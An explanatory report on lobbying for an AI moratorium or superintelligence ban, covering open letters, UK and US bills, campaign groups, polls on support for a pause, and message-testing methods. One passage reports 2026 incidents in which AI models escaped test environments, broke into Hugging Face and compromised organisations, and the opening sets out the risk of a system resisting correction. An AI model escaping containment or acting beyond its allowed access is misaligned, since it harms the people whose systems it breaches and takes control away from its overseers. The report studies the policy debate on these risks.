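# Lobbying for an AI Moratorium: How Messages About Existential Risk Are Tested and How Legislators Respond

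## What an AI moratorium would stop, and who lobbies over it

An AI moratorium is a halt to developing artificial intelligence above a stated level of capability, for a fixed time or until developers and governments meet some condition. A law may impose it, or developers may agree to it among themselves. A superintelligence ban is a lasting prohibition on building AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Since 2023, campaigners have asked legislators, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom, for a moratorium or a ban, arguing that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Parts of the technology industry lobby against such limits or for looser ones.

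The campaigners' central claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. "Extinction risk" refers only to the first of these. Developers train AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what a system will pursue. If a system far more capable than people pursued something nobody intended, it might resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, take this danger seriously, as do some of the people who build the systems. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping its models aligned with their users' interests, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While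 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Many specialists give figures near 10%, but these are personal judgements that cannot be checked against past cases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the campaigners' claim. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build controls into the systems they design.

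### From a six-month pause to a ban

The first proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories called for a pause of at least six months, during which no AI laboratory would train a system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Laboratories could still make existing systems safer and more accurate, and they would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

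The signatories left enforcement to the companies, but said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not pause quickly. They wanted a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. They also did not say how to measure "more powerful", which a regulator would need to know before ordering a company to abandon a training run. More than 31,000 people have signed, but the major laboratories kept training models.

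Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It proposes no remedy, so it needs no time limit or enforcer. That may be why Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio and continue building more capable models. A legislator could likewise accept the statement in full and still vote against a halt.

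The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025, when signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. The text doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether these conditions had been met. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015.

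Those signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Hardin quoted, said it only demanded adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Both readings fit the text. The prohibition would end once its conditions were met, as Russell implied, but if nobody has the authority to declare them met, it would work much like a permanent ban.

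In 2026, after a summer of accidents, the demand for a moratorium moved from open letters into bills. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes both cases and includes Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction than about developers' ability to lose control of a test, but they gave campaigners recent examples to cite.

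Two bills followed in September. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban superintelligence outright and give the government powers to enforce the ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would combine a permanent ban with a pause on advanced AI that would last until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules.

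A pause and a ban would draw different opponents. A pause at today's frontier would halt the next training run at a handful of companies and immediately cost them money. A superintelligence ban would remove no product from the market, so campaigners can promise legislators that hospitals, firms and armed forces will keep the AI they have. But superintelligence is hard to define for this purpose. A definition based on ability, like the one the Future of Life Institute used in 2025, would prohibit harmless systems along with dangerous ones. The UK bill instead defines it by danger. According to the wording quoted by Mondaq, it covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities. A regulator would then have to establish what a system could do before anyone had built it. To address this, the bill would let the government monitor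 and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. If ministers read that word broadly, a ban on a future system could also constrain work today.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, which means slowing it down without stopping it. Andrea Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower approach to superintelligence does nothing about the threat, and that only a worldwide prohibition would. The disagreement is over whether extra time would help. It would help a good deal if researchers could use it to learn to control such systems, which was the argument for the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. Otherwise, delay would only postpone the threat.

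### The other "AI moratorium"

In US politics, "AI moratorium" often means a federal freeze on state AI laws, which is nearly the opposite of a moratorium on AI development because it restricts regulators rather than developers. This report calls such a freeze a pre-emption moratorium, after the legal term for federal law overriding state law.

On 13 May 2025 a House committee passed a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate's version, of 5 June, made the freeze a condition for receiving money from a federal broadband programme. States could still have passed new laws, but they would have had little reason to, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. That title uses "AI moratorium" to mean a freeze on enforcing state AI laws,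 which readers could easily mistake for a pause on AI itself. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A headline about senators rejecting an AI moratorium would therefore describe a vote to keep state regulation.

The effort to override state laws continued after the vote. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither is a statute.

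A US official who speaks of encouraging "superintelligence" may now mean AI in general, including chatbots. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware of the technical sense. The American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

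### Three routes to a legislator

Direct lobbying is contact with legislators or their staff through meetings, briefings, evidence to committees or draft bills. The campaign group ControlAI drafted its prohibition with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and then looked for lawmakers to introduce it, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Groups also help legislators informally. The MP who opened a debate in the UK Parliament on 10 December 2025 thanked two people from the group PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This is evidence that the group had access to him, but not that it changed his mind, since an MP who opens a debate on the dangers of AI probably worried about them already.

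Industry also lobbies over state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it. He signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Outside lobbying works on the people a legislator listens to. Constituents write emails, protesters stand outside offices, and campaigners buy advertisements or publish opinion articles. In his article, an example of such lobbying, Miotti describes how a public event can help a campaign inside Parliament. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026, warning that the builders of superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, Miotti writes, more than 70 parliamentarians publicly called on the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill.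 The timing suggests that the warning helped, but ControlAI had already been working with lawmakers, and no one can say how many would have signed without Coxon's warning.

Election spending aims to influence who sits in the legislature and what sitting members fear will happen at the next election. In the US it goes mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. American charities may lobby within limits but may not take part in election campaigns, so campaigners need a separate organisation for election spending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the finding combines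 the two subjects, it cannot separate fear of extinction from anger about a local data centre.

### The organisations

ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded and runs, wants to prohibit superintelligence and focuses on briefing legislators. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause and focuses more on protests and local supporters. The Future of Life Institute, which has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organised the letters of 2023 and 2025 and pays for public campaigns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California spent most of its history on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. Its leaders now argue that governments must halt development internationally because nobody is close to solving that problem.

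Two smaller nonprofits are relevant mainly for their audience research. The Existential Risk Observatory, based in the Netherlands, informs the public about existential risks and has studied how people respond to that information. The Seismic Foundation researches what different groups of people think about AI and uses the results to plan how to communicate AI's risks.

Leading the Future and Public First work through elections. Investors and executives in the AI industry set up Leading the Future, a super PAC, in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Two former members of Congress founded Public First, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic. AI companies and their investors therefore fund both sides of the argument over regulation, although Public First does not campaign for a moratorium.

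### Frames, narratives and message testing

All these groups have to choose how to frame their message, meaning which aspect of the issue to put first. A campaigner with two minutes in a legislator's office has to pick one frame, but the signatories of the 2023 letter used several. In a single paragraph, they asked whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs and replace humanity, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation.

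A narrative is a message in the form of a story. Coxon's resignation can be told as a narrative in which an engineer looks at what his colleagues are building, becomes alarmed and quits. Hubinger's "above 10%" is expert information about much the same worry. Researchers can investigate which of the two persuades better, and whether the answer is the same for a voter and a senator.

Message testing means comparing wordings on a sample of people before using them in a campaign. For example, a tester could describe the 2025 statement to half the sample in Russell's terms, as a demand for adequate safety measures, and to the other half as a global ban, assigning people at random. If support differed by more than chance would explain, the tester could attribute the difference to the wording, because the statement was the same. In a simpler and cheaper test, people read both descriptions and say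 which they find more convincing, but people are often poor judges of what would change their minds.

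## How polls measure support for a pause

US polls since 2023 have put public support for pausing advanced AI between 51% and 69%. Part of that spread comes from differences between samples and years, but the pollsters also asked different questions. Each had to decide how to describe the pause, whom to name as supporters, whether to give a reason against it, and whether to offer "not sure" as an answer.

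The figure also depends on who answers. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the polling firm Verasight recruited 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 through randomly chosen addresses, random text messages and online targeting. It then weighted the answers by age, sex, race, income, education and place. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each one's answers count for more. Weighting reduces precision somewhat. Verasight gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for a purely random sample of that size.

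A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. With that many respondents, chance alone would move the result by less than a percentage point. But YouGov had told them that 1,000 technology leaders wanted the pause, without mentioning any opponents, and a larger sample would not correct for any bias this caused.

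### Cues and counter-arguments in the 2023 polls

The think tank Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question the same month. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, told 2,444 US adults only that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, and added brief information about others who disagreed. They wanted to reduce demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the pollster wants. They found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

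Wording may not explain the whole 18-point gap. Elsey and Moss also compared their result with another YouGov poll, which had used three framings of the question and found 58% to 61% support. Support was 60% under the framing that included a short statement of the opposing view, so a brief counter-argument seems to have made little difference.

Something else must explain much of the remaining nine points. Opposition was four points higher in the Rethink Priorities poll than under YouGov's two-sided framing, and the share of people who took no side was five points higher, so part of the gap may come from how easy each pollster made it to stay neutral. The pollsters also drew respondents from different sources. Rethink Priorities recruited on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole adult population would have answered.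 Such a model can correct for having too many graduates, but not easily for other ways that people who take online surveys differ from the population.

A single sentence of opposition is also a weak substitute for an industry campaign. The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, went further in September 2023, when it had YouGov put the "better us than China" argument to 1,118 Americans in five different ways. A majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. TIME reported a similar finding from the institute's polling, but there the alternative was to race ahead "unconstrained by domestic regulations", which few people would defend in those words. The institute isn't neutral either. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks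 from superintelligence. Its figures may still be accurate, but it has a cause to promote and chooses which objections to test.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks American attitudes to AI, 71% were in favour when asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% were opposed when asked whether they opposed it. If the two groups of respondents were comparable, those figures should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 108%, so at least eight points came from whether the question asked about support or opposition. The same tendency may have inflated the survey's 69% support for a six-month pause.

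### A pause, a slowdown or a ban

By 2025 pollsters were describing a different pause. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" wanted to halt work on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks". The pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven per cent favoured it, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

Verasight asked about pausing systems that outperform humans at most tasks, a much higher threshold than the GPT-4 level in the 2023 letter. Such systems are close to what the Future of Life Institute calls superintelligence, so a respondent could support the pause without expecting to lose any product already on the market. Support may also depend on the condition that the pause lasts until Congress regulates AI. Someone who mainly wants regulation could support the pause as a way to get it, but might feel differently if Congress went ten years without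 agreeing on any rules.

In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill that pairs a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The firm published the results one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most respondents had probably answered before they could hear his warning.

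Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban together, so its 68% figure doesn't measure support for either one alone. The AIMS survey asked about them separately and found 69% support for a six-month pause and 63% for a ban on AI smarter than humans. Support for the ban was only six points lower, although it is a much larger demand. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll also found that 63% of voters favoured regulation that actively prevents superintelligence.

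| Poll | Sample | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause; 1,000 technology leaders in favour, no opponents mentioned | 69% for |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Pause on some AI research; "some" technology leaders in favour, others against | 51% for, 25% against, 24% neutral or don't know |
| AIMS, 2023 | US adults | Six-month pause on AI development | 69% for |
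| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist; "some experts" in favour | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

Support was almost the same in the Verasight poll (67%) and the Data for Progress poll (68%), but opposition was nine points higher in the second. Fewer of the likely voters in that poll may have been unsure, because they follow politics more closely than other adults and a bill in the news gives them something to take sides on. Among people with an opinion, support was about 80% in the Verasight poll, 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. A campaigner could honestly quote 51%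 or 67% from the Rethink Priorities poll, depending on whether the undecided are counted.

All five pollsters asked people to accept or reject a single proposal. CBS News and YouGov gave 2,051 adults a wider choice in mid-September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted a complete stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). This is consistent with the other polls, because a temporary pause is less than a complete stop, and someone who would prefer slower development may well say yes to a pause when the only other answer is no. The result suggests that the two-thirds who support a pause include many people who would be content with the "pacing" that the heads of AI companies now propose and that ControlAI rejects as inadequate.

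Questions about the speed of AI development measure support for a moratorium even less directly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. *UK Compass*, by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, reports that 65% of UK adults said "too fast" in December 2025. It is easy to mistake these answers for support for a policy. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) says that 70% of Americans under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", apparently restating an answer about whether it is moving too fast. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still not want the government to intervene, or not want the United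 States to slow down alone.

People also hold views that can be used to argue both for and against a pause. In an Ipsos poll of March 2026, listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance.

Some pollsters try to get more realistic answers by mentioning a drawback. Gallup found that 80% of Americans want the government to prioritise AI safety even if that slows development. The campaign group Demand Progress found that 57% want more government oversight of AI companies even if progress is slower. Both figures appear in Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*. The drawback is the same in each question, so the 23-point gap is probably partly due to "safety" being a more attractive term than "government oversight", though the polls also used different samples, which may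 explain some of it. Slower progress is also a vague drawback, and none of these questions mentioned that a pause might lower share prices or delay a medicine.

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This figure can also mislead anyone searching for polls on an "AI moratorium", because many of those voters may well favour a pause on AI itself.

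### Concern about losing control

Elsey and Moss (2023) found that people who expected more harm from AI, worried more about it or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause. For ordinary regulation by a federal agency, the links with worry and belief in extinction were too weak to rely on. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer research. Respondents supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These findings suggest that a legislator can build a majority for safety rules without persuading anybody that extinction is likely. Support for a moratorium may depend more on that belief, although the 2023 evidence is a correlation from one survey.

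Estimates of how many people fear losing control of AI depend on the question's wording and which answers are counted, even within Verasight's 2025 survey. *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use", while *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of the same sample were concerned about "AI dominating humans". The first phrase could describe a bank that lets software refuse loans, whereas the second suggests a science-fiction scenario. Both totals also include people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without them, concern about domination falls from 69% to 41%.

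One account says the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) instead reports that such concern has held steady, with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. The paper deserves more weight because two of its authors work at Seismic and had the data. The claim of a 31-point drop should be set aside unless someone produces two comparable surveys that support it. A gap almost that large can appear without any change in opinion if one person counts everybody who is concerned and another counts only those who are very concerned, as the Verasight figures show.

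The evidence that concern is "steady" is also thin. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a UK government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own from June 2025. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes the second as a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Two polls by different organisations, in different sets of countries, can show that concern was widespread on both occasions, but they can't establish a trend.

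### What people objected to in the extinction statement

In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and 26% disagreed. To learn why people disagreed, it showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. It then sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one reply could fall under several.

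The most common objection, in 36% of these replies, was that other problems matter more. Many people objected that the statement ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Respondents younger than the median age were much more likely than older ones to say that something else should come first (43% against 28%), though this finding was exploratory and the researchers advise confirming it with a larger sample.

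Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. One person could not believe the danger was close because Siri still failed to take down text messages reliably. That was a reasonable view of the assistants of 2023, but it is much less reasonable now. People who object on these grounds might change their minds as systems improve, or after incidents like those of summer 2026, but nobody has surveyed them again to find out.

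Beliefs about how AI works came up less often. About 9% said that people would always control AI, often because people program it, and 5% said that AI was not intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do harm. Another 9% mentioned AI's benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, a reaction that campaigners often worry about.

These percentages describe people who had already disagreed, so "other priorities" accounts for roughly one in nine of the full sample. The sample was also not nationally representative. The researchers caution that people may not know why they hold a view and may produce a reason only when asked. Removing the comparison with nuclear war would therefore address the most frequent complaint but might not increase support. Finding out whether it did would require a message test with random assignment, like those the Existential Risk Observatory and others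 have since run on messages about extinction.

### Why a majority may not move a legislator

The most common objection was about priorities, which is also where support for a pause has been weakest. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Elsey and Moss measured something close to it by asking how much people worried about AI in their daily lives. Their survey found twice as much support as opposition for a pause, but 72% of respondents worried only a little or not at all. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

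Worry has grown since then. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that 56% of about 5,600 adults worried only a little or not at all. But AI was not yet a leading political issue. That June, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a public problem.

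Polls on a single topic don't show how people rank it against other issues, because the pollster has already chosen the topic. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC in September 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the pollster did not ask them to rank the issue against the price of food.

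If two-thirds of constituents favour a pause but hardly any would change their vote over it, a legislator risks little by ignoring them, and supporting the pause could bring a well-funded opponent. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the policy. They conclude that campaigners should first make AI matter more to voters, and that messages about everyday harms will do this better than messages about extinction.

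These rankings may understate how much AI matters politically. *UK Compass* argues that people encounter AI through issues they already care about, such as jobs, prices and the health service, and so may not name it as a separate problem. It found that voters leaving the Labour Party were markedly more concerned about AI than those staying, though it doesn't claim that AI was the only reason they left. In the United States, the November 2026 exit poll suggests that AI and data centres together had become a voting issue. Neither finding identifies the people who would vote for or against a candidate over a moratorium.

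A salient issue helps a politician only if voters trust one side more than the other to handle it. Pointer reports that AP-NORC found 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. A party could see that as a chance to gain voters' trust or as a reason to say little about AI.

Several leading Democrats seemed to take the second view in August 2026, when Axios asked possible presidential candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI development (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said the congresswoman was leading a bill for a moratorium on data centres, and declined to comment on halting AI development. Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on building data centres in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

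## Ranking messages against one another

Trippenbach and colleagues advise beginning with everyday harms, partly because existential risk came last of six themes in a message test they ran in October 2025. The test used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which respondents repeatedly pick the strongest and weakest message from small sets.

### How MaxDiff works

The researchers surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited participants online through five companies that keep lists of people willing to take surveys, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

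They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. All 18 were similar in length. One of the mental health messages read: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

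Suppose someone sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least. Then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, so the two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons. Fifteen such questions give 75 comparisons per person, without anyone having to put all 18 messages in order.

Together the respondents answered 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 questions. They saw four messages each time, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest way to score a message is:

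score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, the message "AI could do your job by next year" appears 3,540 times, and respondents pick it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for one always picked as best. If respondents chose at random, they would pick a message as best about a quarter of the times it appeared and as worst another quarter, so its score would be about zero.

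With this many showings, chance has little effect on the scores. If people picked at random and every pick were independent, a message's score would stay within about 0.02 of zero 19 times out of 20. The real margin is wider, because the same person judges each message several times and weighting reduces precision, but 0.17 would still fall well outside it.

A message that respondents pick as best 900 times and as worst 900 times scores zero, and so does one that hardly anybody picks as either. A group that needs a few hundred committed volunteers might still be able to use the divisive message, but would have no use for the dull one.

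The scores are also entirely relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would lead people to sign petitions or none would. The researchers also had no baseline group of people who saw no messages, so they can't tell whether reading any of the messages changed anybody's mind.

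Trippenbach and colleagues chose MaxDiff partly because people who rate messages one at a time tend to score everything highly. But ratings record how strongly people feel. Clearer Thinking, a group that makes free tools for better reasoning, asked Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". It found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, so people who worried more about one thing generally worried more about the others. MaxDiff hides this overall level of worry because it forces a ranking, so someone who is frightened of everything about AI and someone who is unconcerned about all of it can give identical answers.

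### Jobs first, existential risk last

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | Strongest among people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Strong, with the least variation between messages | Strong among the same older group and among women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
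| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | Strongest among ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | Ages 35 to 44 were more receptive |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Fourth of six among ages 18 to 24 |

In their abstract, the researchers call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates their result. It came last or second to last in most groups, but adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it above two other themes. This exception may rest on little more than 100 people, since about one American adult in eight is in that age group.

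Each theme's average depends on only three messages. The mental health theme scored negative only because of the message about the AI therapist; the other two averaged zero. A single message could also have skewed the average for existential risk, since three messages are a small sample of the ways to tell people that AI might kill everyone. The researchers acknowledge that they could test only a few messages, but they argue that the theme matters more than the tactic.

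The researchers use "tactic" to mean the way a message makes its point. In messages about jobs and children, stating a risk worked better than vivid storytelling or saying that experts or other people agree. This seems to be only weak evidence against narratives, because the researchers kept every message short, and one sentence leaves little room for a story like that of Coxon's resignation.

The date of the test may also have affected the ranking. The researchers suggest that inflation and the cost of living boosted the jobs messages, and that worries about global security boosted the weapons messages. They ran the test nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so no respondent could have had that incident in mind when judging a message about losing control.

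A theme's rank depends on which other themes are tested. Disinformation was not among the six. In June 2026, Futurion, a Swedish think tank on working life, published a follow-up to Seismic's survey, in which Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment. The order also changed in a British trial by the research group Social Change Lab, where environmental harms scored 100 for willingness to act, jobs 58 and extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Extinction therefore came last in two tests that used different methods in two countries, and this evidence is stronger than the evidence for putting jobs first.

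In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared a great deal about AI and employment but rarely saw it as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs might therefore lead a worker to sign up for a course rather than put pressure on a legislator.

### Choosing an audience

The researchers also used Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries to help decide whom a campaign should address. Respondents had placed themselves on 15 sliders, each between two opposing statements, and the researchers looked for groups of people with similar answers.

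The researchers began with principal component analysis, which turns many overlapping answers into a few combined scores. For example, if people who distrust AI companies also tend to expect AI to hurt the economy, the method can merge much of both answers into one score. The first score captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and each later score captures as much as possible of what remains. The first three scores together captured 49% of the variation. Without this step, a survey with five questions on civic life and one on the economy would sort people mostly by their answers about civic life.

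The researchers then fitted a Gaussian mixture model. If each respondent is a point on a map, the model treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds, each densest in the middle. It estimates each cloud's size, position and shape, and the probability that each person belongs to it. The researchers assigned people to their most probable cloud.

More clouds fit the data better, but with enough of them the model starts to describe accidents of the sample. To choose the number, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion:

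BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L measures how well the model fits, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. With 10,000 respondents, log n is about 9.2, so each additional quantity has to raise log L by more than about 4.6 to lower the BIC. The researchers chose 20 groups. The public may not divide naturally into 20 types, because a mixture model will also split a smooth spread of opinion into several groups if the spread isn't bell-shaped.

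The Seismic Foundation named five groups as closest to taking civic action, and Trippenbach and colleagues give priority to two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and trust it more than most people do, but they fear for their jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians", who number 31.2 million, are generally richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about society than about their own jobs, and 60% think AI has too little regulation.

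A message about job losses may therefore suit the Urbanites better than the Guardians. The MaxDiff test does not show whether it does, because the researchers ran it four months later on a separate American sample and reported the results by age, gender, parenthood and vote. Their advice on what to tell each group comes from that group's survey answers and from focus groups.

### Three explanations for the low score

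Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. The evidence for all three comes from research on other subjects. The message test did not vary any of them separately, so it can't confirm any of these explanations, even if its results are consistent with them.

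The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their existing views. The theory implies that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention and then provokes denial. But weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, and messages about them did better than those about existential risk. Messages about children were among the strongest, even though focus-group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. A defender of the theory could answer that someone else's death doesn't remind people of their own, which might explain the result for children but hardly the one for weapons.

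Other evidence also fits poorly with denial. In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Some may have given the answer they thought he wanted, but so many would be unlikely to report more concern if most people reflexively pushed the subject away.

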